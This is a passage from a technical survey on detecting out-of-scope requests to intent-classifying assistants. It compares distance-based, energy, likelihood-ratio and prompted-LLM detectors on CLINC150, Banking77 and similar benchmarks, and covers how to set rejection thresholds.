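Zhang and colleagues built their near-OOD tests to contain many such confusable pairs. They took two domains from CLINC150, banking and credit cards, with 15 intents each. In each domain they kept ten intents as known and held out five that resembled some of the ten. In banking, for example, the known intents include asking for a bill's balance and asking why an account is blocked, while the held-out intents include asking when a bill is due and asking to freeze an account. The third test is their random split of Banking77. The far-OOD queries in all three tests come from CLINC150's out-of-scope set.

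They fine-tuned five encoders and rejected queries whose highest intent probability was low. The table gives results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, with ten training examples per intent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, rounded to the nearest percent. Precision is a poor way to compare the two CLINC150 tests, because one has 1,000 far-OOD queries and the other has only 350 near-OOD ones.

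| Known intents | OOD queries | OOD caught | Supported requests rejected | Accuracy on supported requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 banking | near | 86.4% | 23% | 76.6% |
| 10 banking | far | 95.6% | 9% | 89.2% |
| 10 credit card | near | 83.9% | 19% | 81.0% |
| 10 credit card | far | 94.6% | 12% | 87.5% |
| 50 from Banking77 | near | 79.1% | 34% | 59.7% |
| 50 from Banking77 | far | 94.0% | 17% | 70.3% |

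On Banking77, the detector missed a fifth of the near-OOD requests and rejected a third of the requests it should have accepted. These figures overstate how well it would work in a deployed assistant. The researchers tuned the threshold on development data containing OOD queries, and they tuned it separately for the near and far cases, whereas a deployed assistant has one threshold for both.

RoBERTa was more confident on near-OOD banking queries when trained on the full training set than when trained on five examples per intent. It assigned most queries from a held-out intent to one or two known intents. Shared words explain only part of this pattern. In the masking test, the model also labelled what remained of a request about improving a credit score as a request to change a credit limit, with a probability of 0.86.

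ToD-BERT, an encoder with additional pretraining on task-oriented dialogues, also did no better than RoBERTa overall. Contrastive training did not help much either.

Distance scores show the same gap between near and far inputs. *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023) treats CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as far-OOD and held-out Banking77 intents as the harder near-OOD case. Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, tested the nearest-neighbour score on CLINC150 and on Banking77 with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the intents known. AUROC was 97.9% on CLINC150 and 92% to 93% on Banking77. Their method saves storage by representing the training embeddings with a small set of overlapping clusters, but it improved the Banking77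 figures by less than half a percentage point.

### Energy against Mahalanobis distance

Lin and Gu (2023) provide the most useful direct comparison in *FLatS*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for five epochs, chose the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, and computed several scores from the same model. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, averaged over five seeds.

| Dataset | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
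|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 95.7 / 19.1 | 96.2 / 15.8 | 97.6 / 12.3 | 97.5 / 13.5 |
| Banking77, held-out intents | 83.4 / 56.2 | 82.6 / 51.0 | 92.6 / 41.5 | 92.7 / 42.0 |
| SNIPS, held-out intents | 79.2 / 56.2 | 75.1 / 40.6 | 94.3 / 13.8 | 94.4 / 13.4 |
| ROSTD | 75.4 / 51.2 | 76.5 / 52.5 | 99.7 / 1.1 | 99.7 / 0.7 |

*Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) independently reproduces the CLINC150 row almost exactly, which makes the row trustworthy. In its test, RoBERTa reached 96.3% and 16.0% with energy and 97.6% and 12.7% with Mahalanobis distance. On a smaller version of the training set, Mahalanobis distance still led by one point in AUROC. With BERT, Ouyang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points, and energy had the better AUPR. For an assistant with many varied intents, replacing energy with Mahalanobis distance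 therefore catches perhaps two to four more unsupported queries per hundred.

On Banking77, Mahalanobis distance scored ten AUROC points higher than energy. This is the best available evidence that a distance score helps with near-OOD intents, but an FPR95 of 41.5% means it still accepts about two in five unsupported banking requests.

The ROSTD row is weak evidence. Podolskiy and colleagues got an AUROC of 99.3% on this dataset with RoBERTa and MSP, compared with 75.4% here, and even the models that Talur and colleagues trained on five examples per intent exceeded 92%. The set-up, perhaps the choice of known classes, seems to have made the output-based scores perform worse. The SNIPS results for MSP and energy are also much lower than in other studies. They vary very little between seeds, which suggests that Lin and Gu used a single split, possibly a difficult one.

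There is better evidence that energy performs poorly on SNIPS. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, its FPR95 was more than five times that of Mahalanobis distance. The methods that use the classifier's embeddings all did better than those that use its outputs. DOC, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each intent, had an FPR95 of 49%, about as bad as energy's, while two methods based on local density in the embedding space had 7% and 9%.

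The number of intents may explain why the two families perform so similarly on CLINC150 and so differently on SNIPS. Five logits retain far less information about a 768-dimensional embedding than 150 do. The few-shot results are consistent with this explanation: energy scores match shrinkage-corrected Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 and are slightly worse on the datasets with few intents. Those datasets differ in many other ways, but ROSTD has two versions built from the same requests, one with 12 intents and one with those intents merged into three. When Talur and colleagues tested both with five training examples per intent, the distance's lead over energy was 0.5 points of AUROC with 12 intents and 1.5 points with three. This is also consistent with the explanation, although merging the intents cut the training set from 60 examples to 15, and the change in the lead is smaller than the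 usual variation between repeats.

Mahalanobis distance matched the nearest-neighbour score in Lin and Gu's tests, but it can fall well behind with an older encoder. In *UniNL*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a recurrent network on CLINC150 and got an F1 on unsupported queries of 54.9% for MSP, 65.2% for a Mahalanobis-type Gaussian score and 72.3% for the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The result fits the geometric explanation, since the low-variance directions that make Mahalanobis distance effective appeared clearly only in the fine-tuned transformer.

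Training with artificial outliers can close the gap between energy and Mahalanobis distance. On CLINC150, the outliers in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* lowered the FPR of energy from 16.0% to 12.2% and the FPR of Mahalanobis distance from 12.7% to 12.3%. A team that already trains with good outliers has little reason to prefer one score over the other on this dataset.

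Lin and Gu also tested GNOME, which averages the frozen and fine-tuned distances and worked best when the type of shift was unknown. It did slightly worse than the fine-tuned distance alone on all four intent datasets, raising FPR95 on CLINC150 from 12.3% to 14.9%. This loss is modest given that GNOME also helps detect texts from other domains.

The FLatS paper proposes scoring a text by its nearest-neighbour distance to the training data minus half its nearest-neighbour distance to Wikipedia sentences. A query that resembles Wikipedia more than it resembles the supported requests gets a higher score. Compared with the nearest-neighbour score alone, FLatS reduced FPR95 from 13.5% to 9.9% on CLINC150, but only from 42.0% to 40.0% on Banking77. Wikipedia is a poor stand-in for unsupported banking requests, which look much more like supported requests than like Wikipedia sentences.

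### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods have high scores on these datasets, but the scores are F1 at a fixed threshold and come from a different test design, which treats only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and the rest as OOD.

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two frozen sentence encoders. One is a general-purpose model, and the other has learned to reconstruct corrupted sentences from unlabelled text in the target domain. A small network with 1.5 million trainable parameters assigns each query to a known intent or an additional OOD class. The training examples for the OOD class are questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and artificial embeddings made by mixing embeddings from two different intents. At test time, the system also rejects queries whose top probability falls below a threshold (0.7 in the experiments).

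The multi-cluster method from 2026 takes the simpler approach of fitting boundaries around a frozen encoder's embeddings. Two separate stages then classify the accepted queries. The table gives F1 on OOD queries, in percent, when 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents are known.

| Method | CLINC150 | Banking77 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 98.6 / 96.5 / 92.5 | 96.6 / 94.4 / 91.2 | 97.2 / 94.0 / 90.1 |
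| Multi-cluster boundaries | 95.0 / 92.0 / 87.1 | 94.0 / 88.2 / 86.5 | 94.5 / 89.7 / 75.6 |

These F1 scores cannot be compared with an AUROC of 98.4%, because F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of unsupported queries in the test set. On CLINC150, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance caught 92.7% of unsupported queries and wrongly flagged 5% of supported ones. At those rates, F1 would be 86% on the standard test set, which has 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported queries, and 96% on DROID's test set for 25% known intents, which has 1,140 supported and 4,560 unsupported queries. Rejecting every query in DROID's test set would give 89%.

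The same effect accounts for much of the fall in F1 as more intents become known. Suppose a detector always catches 90% of OOD queries and wrongly flags 20% of ID ones. On Banking77's 3,080 test queries, its F1 drops from 92% to 72% as the share of known intents rises from 25% to 75%, only because OOD queries become rarer. Mou and colleagues report a similar drop with BERT, from 92.5% to 69.4%. The nearest-neighbour AUROC that Gulati and colleagues measured on Banking77 fell by less than one point over the same range. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* instead attributes the fall in F1 to greater overlap in meaning between supported and unsupported requests.

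The lead over older methods is uncertain too. Most of the baseline figures in the two papers agree to the second decimal place, though the papers describe different test sets. At least some of these figures must therefore come from earlier publications or a shared source, and the new methods were not tested on the same queries as the baselines. In *DROID*, the MSP results for StackOverflow are also identical to those for CLINC150.

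DROID's Banking77 test is easier than it appears because it adds 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150. With 25% of intents known, these far-OOD queries make up a third of the OOD data. The best second encoder for Banking77 had also been adapted to CLINC150 text, which may have helped it recognise them. With half the intents known, replacing it with a version that lacked this adaptation lowered the F1 on OOD queries from 92.9% to 78.8%. The paper says the threshold was tuned on ID data only, but the validation set includes 221 open-domain negatives.

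The multi-cluster method also used OOD samples to set the width of its boundaries, and its small gain on OOD queries was not worth the accuracy it lost on supported requests. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its F1 on OOD queries was one point higher than that of DA-ADB, an older method that learns one boundary per intent. Its average F1 on the known intents was 66%, compared with 88% for DA-ADB.

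One of its ablations replaced the 22-million-parameter sentence encoder used for rejection with a 135-million-parameter generative model and left the other stages unchanged. On CLINC150 with half the intents known, F1 on OOD queries fell from 92.0% to 78.7%. An encoder's pretraining can matter more than its size, at least for small models.

A score can rank queries well but still give poor results at a particular threshold. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa detected only 58% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, compared with 86% for a prompted Claude model. Yet other studies report an AUROC above 95% for RoBERTa on this dataset with every score they tested. Reporting AUROC and FPR95 alongside F1 shows whether a weak result comes from the ranking or the threshold.

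## Using large generative models as encoders or as judges

A large language model can help detect OOD inputs in two ways. Its internal states can replace RoBERTa's embeddings in the scores described so far, or the model can be prompted to judge whether a request fits any supported intent. Using the internal states works very well for texts from other domains and less well for new intents. Prompting needs no training data but takes far longer per request.

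### What changes with a decoder-only model

In BERT and RoBERTa, every token's vector draws on the whole sentence. Models that generate text, such as Meta's LLaMA, are usually *decoder-only*. They learn to predict the next token, so each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and most detectors use it as the embedding.

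Averaging over all the tokens is still possible, and Barkley and colleagues did so with frozen generative models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compared the last token, the mean and the maximum for Mahalanobis distance on a safety classifier built from Gemma 2 9B, and the last token worked best. But fine-tuning had trained the last token's embedding to separate safe texts from unsafe ones, so the result may not hold for a frozen model.

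The embeddings are also much larger. LLaMA-7B has 4,096 coordinates per token, and LLaMA-65B has 8,192. A shared covariance at 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free entries, 28 times as many as for RoBERTa-base. With 100 examples per class, an invertible covariance requires at least eight classes for RoBERTa-base, 42 for LLaMA-7B and 83 for LLaMA-65B. Even with the full CLINC150 training set, under the Gaussian assumption used earlier, new ID texts would have an average squared distance 1.4 times that of the fitting texts for LLaMA-7B and 2.3 times for LLaMA-65B, compared with 1.08 times for RoBERTa-base. Setting the threshold on held-out data therefore matters more for the larger models.

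The logits change meaning as well. A generative model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary (32,000 for LLaMA), and they rank possible next tokens instead of classes. *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which covers the detection of false statements in generated text, gives the energy score in this setting as

$$s_{\text{vocab}}(x)=-T\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal V}e^{z_t/T},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit for token $t$ coming next after the text $x$, and $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. A low value means that at least one continuation has a high logit. That is a weak sign that an assistant supports the request, because a fluent question about television has plausible continuations too. *Semantic Energy* (2025) moves further from OOD detection by averaging an energy over the tokens of a generated answer to judge whether the answer is reliable.

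Vocabulary energy avoids one weakness of the classifier version. LLaMA-7B's output layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so it need not have a null space, and moving the embedding in any direction can change some logit. However, as in a classifier, the training loss does not constrain the overall level of the logits.

### LLaMA as a frozen encoder

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran the first broad test of these scores on large generative models. To get class logits without adding a classifier, they used only the logit for the first token of each class name, such as the tokens that begin "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. Two names that begin with the same token, such as the intents "credit score" and "credit limit", would share a logit, so one has to be renamed.

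They also tested a cosine score, defined as in the work of Zhou and colleagues:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=-\max_i\cos(h,h_i)$$

The $h_i$ are the embeddings of known ID texts. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2-2\cos(h,h_i)$, so this score ranks texts in the same order as the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$.

The far-OOD tests used SST-2 film-review snippets or 20 Newsgroups posts as the known texts and datasets for other tasks as the OOD texts. The near-OOD tests used the banking or travel queries from CLINC150, with half of the intents treated as known. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent for the smallest and largest frozen models.

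| Known texts | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7B | 99.1 / 0.0 | 99.0 / 0.6 | 90.5 / 31.8 | 36.8 / 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 65B | 99.1 / 0.7 | 99.0 / 0.7 | 77.6 / 62.1 | 54.4 / 82.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7B | 99.7 / 0.0 | 99.8 / 0.0 | 44.1 / 92.9 | 57.1 / 78.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65B | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 | 61.6 / 76.4 | 50.8 / 92.5 |
| Banking intents | 7B | 89.6 / 56.8 | 89.1 / 58.7 | 72.0 / 81.4 | 72.2 / 81.8 |
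| Banking intents | 65B | 95.1 / 25.5 | 95.6 / 20.0 | 82.3 / 60.4 | 82.6 / 61.4 |
| Travel intents | 7B | 89.5 / 68.0 | 88.7 / 73.8 | 58.4 / 92.1 | 63.7 / 91.2 |
| Travel intents | 65B | 95.9 / 18.2 | 97.6 / 7.6 | 73.9 / 74.5 | 75.5 / 68.1 |

The far-OOD results match what Uppaal and colleagues found with frozen RoBERTa, and model size hardly matters. Frozen RoBERTa-large already reached a Mahalanobis AUROC of 99.8% on 20 Newsgroups and 97.1% on SST-2, which leaves little room for a 7-billion-parameter model to improve. On new intents, the largest model was clearly better, but performance did not improve steadily with size. For banking, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 89.6%, 90.5% and 89.5% for the 7B, 13B and 30B models, and 95.1% for the 65B model.

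MSP and energy did badly because a frozen model has not been fine-tuned to start its output with a class name. With the 7B model, energy did worse than guessing on SST-2.

Numerical precision also affects the distances. With the 7B model on SST-2, storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 lowered Mahalanobis AUROC by 0.1 points, but storing them in 8 bits lowered it by 3.6 points. Teams often compress large models to save memory, so they should test the detector on the compressed version and fit the means and covariance to that version's embeddings.

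### Fine-tuning, and one example per class

Liu, Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write the class name after the text. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for each score, all in percent.

| Known texts | Examples per class | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
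| 20 Newsgroups | 1 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 99.1 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 71.3 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 10 | 79.6 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | all | 94.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| Banking intents | 1 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Banking intents | 5 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 96.2 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Banking intents | 10 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 96.8 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
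| Banking intents | all | 97.3 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

Mahalanobis distance scores exactly 50% with one example per class because of how the covariance is estimated. Each class mean equals the class's only example, so subtracting the means leaves only zeros. The covariance matrix and its pseudoinverse are therefore zero, so every text gets a distance of 0 and the detector cannot rank them. Shrinkage as defined earlier doesn't help, because it pulls the eigenvalues towards their average, which is also zero. With one example per class, the practical choices are Euclidean distance or cosine.

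With five or ten examples, Mahalanobis distance works but does worse than cosine on banking intents. Talur and colleagues found the same weakness with RoBERTa and largely corrected it with covariance shrinkage. The LLaMA study does not mention using shrinkage, so its results at these sizes show cosine beating Mahalanobis distance with an uncorrected covariance estimate.

Fine-tuning LLaMA on all the data raised the banking AUROC from 89.6% to 95.8% for Mahalanobis distance and from 72.2% to 93.0% for energy. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached only 82.1% and 71.7%. It misclassified most requests about bills as requests for an account balance. LLaMA usually distinguished the two, but it still misclassified "what is the balance on my bills" as an account-balance request.

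The type of fine-tuning also affected detection. On SST-2, replacing LLaMA's output layer with a standard classifier made the distance scores deteriorate during training, as Uppaal and colleagues had found with RoBERTa. Generative fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the label, largely avoided this. The classes still formed separate clusters, but OOD texts stayed apart from them. This comparison covers only one dataset, so generative fine-tuning is worth trying but may not preserve detection in general.

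### Does isotropy explain the cosine result?

Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to *isotropy*, meaning that embeddings point in many directions instead of clustering in a narrow cone. The average cosine between two CLINC150 queries was 0.999 in frozen RoBERTa-large and 0.47 in LLaMA-7B. Full isotropy would give an average near zero, so LLaMA's embeddings are still far from fully isotropic.

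The explanation is plausible for the difference between RoBERTa and LLaMA, but it doesn't account for the difference between cosine and Mahalanobis distance. A narrow cone arises when all embeddings share a large common component, and Mahalanobis distance removes that component for any encoder by subtracting the class means. The AUROCs of the two scores were within two points of each other with frozen LLaMA models and even closer with full fine-tuning. Cosine had a large advantage only with few examples, and this is sufficiently explained by its not needing a covariance estimate. Frozen RoBERTa-large also had a cosine AUROC of 99.8% on 20 Newsgroups, so a narrow cone does not prevent good ranking.

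The result has not held up in every later test either. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used frozen Llama 2 7B on CLINC150's banking and travel data and got cosine AUROCs of only 53% and 64%, compared with 80% and 86% for Mahalanobis distance, so a team should test both methods.

LLaMA dates from early 2023, and newer open models have changed the results less than their other abilities might suggest. Liu, Zhan and colleagues gained about one point by fine-tuning Llama 2 instead of the original LLaMA on banking intents. Li and colleagues tested seven frozen models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and found that far-OOD texts were easy to detect but held-out Banking77 intents remained hard. The strongest commercial models mostly can't be used as encoders because their APIs return text, not hidden states.

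### The ratio of two likelihoods

A generative model also assigns a probability to the text, which can be used as a score without embeddings or class labels. A detector can flag texts to which a model fine-tuned on ID data assigns low probability. However, a text's probability is a product over its tokens, so it falls as the text gets longer.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

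$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)=\sum_t\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Suppose a long newsgroup post has a log-likelihood of −900 under the base model and −800 after fine-tuning on newsgroups, while a short film-review snippet has −30 and −28. The fine-tuned likelihood alone makes the post look far more out-of-distribution than the snippet. Subtracting the fine-tuned log-likelihood from the base one gives −100 for the post and −2 for the snippet, so the snippet correctly gets the higher out-of-distribution score.

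The base model, which was trained on a huge range of human writing, provides a substitute for the unknown density of OOD texts. Relative Mahalanobis distance also uses a broader distribution for this purpose, whereas Gangal and colleagues used a model trained on noisy text.

The next table gives the AUROC, in percent, of the ratio and of distance scores on the same pairs. For 20 Newsgroups, the distance result comes from Uppaal and colleagues, who used a frozen RoBERTa. For the intent datasets, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran the Mahalanobis method of Podolskiy and colleagues on their own splits. The likelihoods come from Llama 2 7B.

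| Known texts | OOD texts | Distance | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 99.0 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| ROSTD | written as OOD | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| SNIPS | two held-out intents | 97.8 | 99.3 | 91.2 |
| CLINC150 | out-of-scope | 98.2 | 91.7 | 82.1 |

On 20 Newsgroups, both methods are nearly perfect. Long posts help the ratio because they contain more tokens on which the fine-tuned model can improve. The 0.8% for likelihood alone is also mostly an effect of length, and reversing the sign of the likelihood score would give an excellent detector of short texts.

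The ratio did best on SNIPS, though on a single split that treated both of the easily confused search intents as known. On CLINC150, it was much worse than Mahalanobis distance, with an FPR95 of 38% against 9%, and the 13-billion-parameter model did no better. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the distance benefits from CLINC150's 150 class labels, which the ratio ignores. The style of the queries probably matters too, since fine-tuning on supported requests makes short questions to an assistant more probable in general, including CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

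The base model can also be a poor model of the OOD texts. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, which are as unlikely under the base model as under the fine-tuned one. On a collection of such messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 96% for likelihood alone. On the Enron emails, which read more like ordinary prose, the ratio had 99% and likelihood alone 72%. When examples of spam were available, fine-tuning the base model on them raised the ratio's AUROC on text messages to 100%.

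The ratio can also do poorly on very short questions. For MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio on the question alone had an AUROC of 13% when the OOD questions were general yes-or-no questions and the known ones came from a set of competition problems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the model answer first and scored the answer. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, for example, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 and answered 30. Scoring the answer alone raised AUROC to 61%, and scoring it given the question raised it to 75%. But for a model specialised in law, scoring the answer given the question had an AUROC of only 13% on the same yes-or-no questions, while scoring the answer alone reached 89%. Scoring the answer alone is safer, but it requires generating a full reply before deciding whether to reject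 the request.

Computing the ratio requires a pass through both models. With LoRA, the models share most of their weights, so the team needs to store only one large model and can switch the added matrices on and off. The ratio is a natural choice for unlabelled text such as legal documents. For an assistant with many labelled intents, Mahalanobis distance on a much smaller encoder works better and takes less compute.

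### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging token embeddings can lose the information a detector needs. *AP-OOD* shows this with two-token texts whose token embeddings have two dimensions. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every OOD text has one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

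The remedy starts by writing Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions. The inverse covariance can be split into $\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$, so that for a mean embedding $\bar h$ and a training mean $\mu$

$$(\bar h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu)=\sum_j\left(w_j^\top\bar h-w_j^\top\mu\right)^2.$$

*AP-OOD* then replaces the plain average with a weighted one that differs for each direction. With $h_s$ for the vector of token $s$, the weights are

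$$a_{js}=\frac{e^{\beta w_j^\top h_s}}{\sum_{r}e^{\beta w_j^\top h_{r}}},$$

so tokens that point along $w_j$ count for more. The method pools all the training tokens in the same way to replace $\mu$. At $\beta=0$, the weights are equal and, with as many directions as coordinates and texts of equal length, the ordinary distance returns.

In the two-token example with $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$, the tokens of an ID text have projections of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled projection is 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a projection of 0, so their weighted average is also 0. The squared difference from the training value is 0 for the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text.

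The method keeps the language model frozen and learns the directions by gradient descent instead of computing them from a covariance. It minimises the average distance of the ID texts minus $\sum_j\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$. Without the second term, setting every $w_j$ to zero would minimise the loss.

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news, with other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD inputs. The table gives results computed from the input texts, in percent and averaged over the four OOD datasets.

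| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, mean of tokens | 88.4 | 39.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, mean of tokens | 80.4 | 60.6 |
| Deep SVDD (learned distance to a centre) | 91.6 | 27.8 |
| *AP-OOD* | 98.9 | 4.7 |

The largest gain was on news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the texts most like the training data, where FPR95 fell from 92% for Mahalanobis distance to 13%. An ablation linked the gain to the pooling, with average FPR95 at 59% for $\beta=0$ and 4% for $\beta=0.25$.

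The method helped less on other tasks. For English-to-French translation, average FPR95 on the inputs fell only from 80% to 75%. On Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, average AUROC rose from 68% with Mahalanobis distance to 87%, but FPR95 was still 56%. Summarisation and translation have no classes, so the Mahalanobis baseline in these tests fits one Gaussian to all the texts. The results therefore do not show how the method compares with the class-based distance on intents.

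The method also needs more data and tuning than estimating a covariance does. The main experiments trained on 100,000 ID texts, and some settings overfitted with 10,000. Training requires no outliers, but *AP-OOD* chose $\beta$ and the number of directions using general web text as stand-in outliers. Scoring adds little time. For 32 texts of 512 tokens, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance, 28 milliseconds for the encoder and 35 seconds for generating the summaries. The case for the method is strongest with large collections and long documents, since averaging can hide much less in a short text such as a ten-word banking request.

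### Asking the model directly

A prompt can replace the score. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model is given a list of possible intents, the definition of an additional out-of-scope label and the preceding conversation, and is instructed to return one label. This requires no fitting because the rejection rule is part of the prompt.

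*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast commercial model, on CLINC150, giving it the intent names but no examples. It was much better than fine-tuned RoBERTa at catching out-of-scope queries. However, RoBERTa had learned "out of scope" as a 151st class from 250 training examples, the approach that Gangal and colleagues had warned against. The result is therefore not a decisive win for prompting, since RoBERTa was not tested with Mahalanobis distance, energy or even a threshold on MSP.

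The two systems also balanced misses against false alarms differently. The table adds the share of supported requests wrongly flagged, calculated from the published recall and F1. The word-count classifier is a logistic regression on weighted word and word-pair counts.

| System | Supported requests labelled correctly | Out-of-scope caught | Supported requests flagged | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
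| Word counts, extra class | 90.7% | 36.4% | 1.0% | under 0.1 ms |
| RoBERTa, extra class | 96.0% | 58.1% | 0.2% | 2.4 ms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 3.5% | 981 ms |

RoBERTa flagged only about 11 of the 4,500 supported requests, while Claude flagged about 158. A fairer comparison for Claude is RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance, which in the studies described earlier caught 87% to 93% of the same out-of-scope queries while flagging 5% of supported ones. On this dataset, a well-built distance detector is therefore about as good as the prompted model, and its classifier makes fewer mistakes on supported requests.

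Latency and price are the main arguments against using Claude on every request. One request in twenty took more than 1.8 seconds. The list price was $0.25 per thousand requests, while RoBERTa ran locally, with hardware costs but no fee per request.

The main argument for using Claude as the classifier is that it can be given a new label list. When the paper split CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, RoBERTa trained on the first app was 96.8% accurate on that app but 0% accurate on the second, because it had no outputs for the new intents. Claude, given the relevant list each time, was 94.3% accurate on the first app and 93.9% on the second. A distance detector fitted to the first app would flag many of the second app's requests instead of mislabelling them, but it would need examples of the new intents to compute their class means before it could accept those requests.

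A prompt can also state distinctions that the training data never required. For example, a definition can specify that the assistant can send text messages but not read them, information that Podolskiy and colleagues' detector lacked. Intent names alone may be too vague, so a team that relies on prompting should write short definitions and test them on near-OOD requests. The Claude study did not include Banking77.

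An embedding score is still the better choice when an assistant has stable intents, many labelled examples and heavy traffic, or when it must answer within a fraction of a second or keep its data on local machines. The score also gives the team a number for every request, so they can choose how many false alarms to accept. With a prompted label, they can control this only by rewriting the prompt or asking for a confidence rating. Prompting is better for a new assistant without examples, or for one whose intents change with every customer.

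The two also work well in sequence. The distance score can be used to accept clearly familiar requests and reject clearly foreign ones, so that only uncertain requests go to the language model. If a tenth of requests are uncertain, screening a million requests costs $25 instead of $250, and the other 90% avoid the one-second wait.

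## Setting the threshold and testing the detector before use

An OOD score only ranks inputs. Before a system can act on it, a team has to decide how high a score must be for the system to reject an input. ID data is enough for that decision:

1. Set aside ID texts that played no part in fine-tuning the encoder or fitting the detector, since distances on the fitting data are too small.
2. Compute the OOD score of each of these texts.
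3. Take the 95th percentile of the scores as the threshold.
4. Reject any new input that scores above it.

The steps are the same for every score, including Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. The 95% figure is a convention, and a team can choose another.

### How many rejections are correct

Podolskiy and colleagues got an FPR95 of 7.3% on CLINC150 with RoBERTa and Mahalanobis distance. The table shows the results of applying that rate to the dataset's test set and to 10,000 requests of which 1% are OOD. In both cases, the threshold rejects 5% of ID inputs.

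| Inputs | ID rejected | OOD rejected | OOD accepted | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD | 225 | 927 | 73 | 80% |
| 9,900 ID and 100 OOD | 495 | 93 | 7 | 16% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but most of its rejections in the second are wrong because supported requests outnumber unsupported ones by 99 to 1. Half of the rejections would be correct if about 5% of the traffic were OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also warns that precision depends on the mix of inputs and that clinical systems mostly see ID data.

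A stricter threshold increases the share of rejections that are correct. If the detector rejected only 1% of ID inputs and still caught 93 OOD inputs, 48% of its rejections would be correct, but in practice the stricter threshold would also make it miss more OOD inputs.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. Asking 495 customers to rephrase a request is a small nuisance, but paying staff to read 588 requests to find 93 may not be worth it. A team can estimate its own figure by labelling a random sample of real requests to find the share that are OOD, which can't be learned from a benchmark.

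### What a conformal threshold guarantees

The 95th percentile of a sample is only an estimate of the true one. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to any score, corrects the estimate slightly. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the version for outliers. Sort the scores of $n$ held-out ID texts, the *calibration set*, from lowest to highest. For a limit $\alpha$ on the share of ID inputs rejected, the threshold is the score with rank

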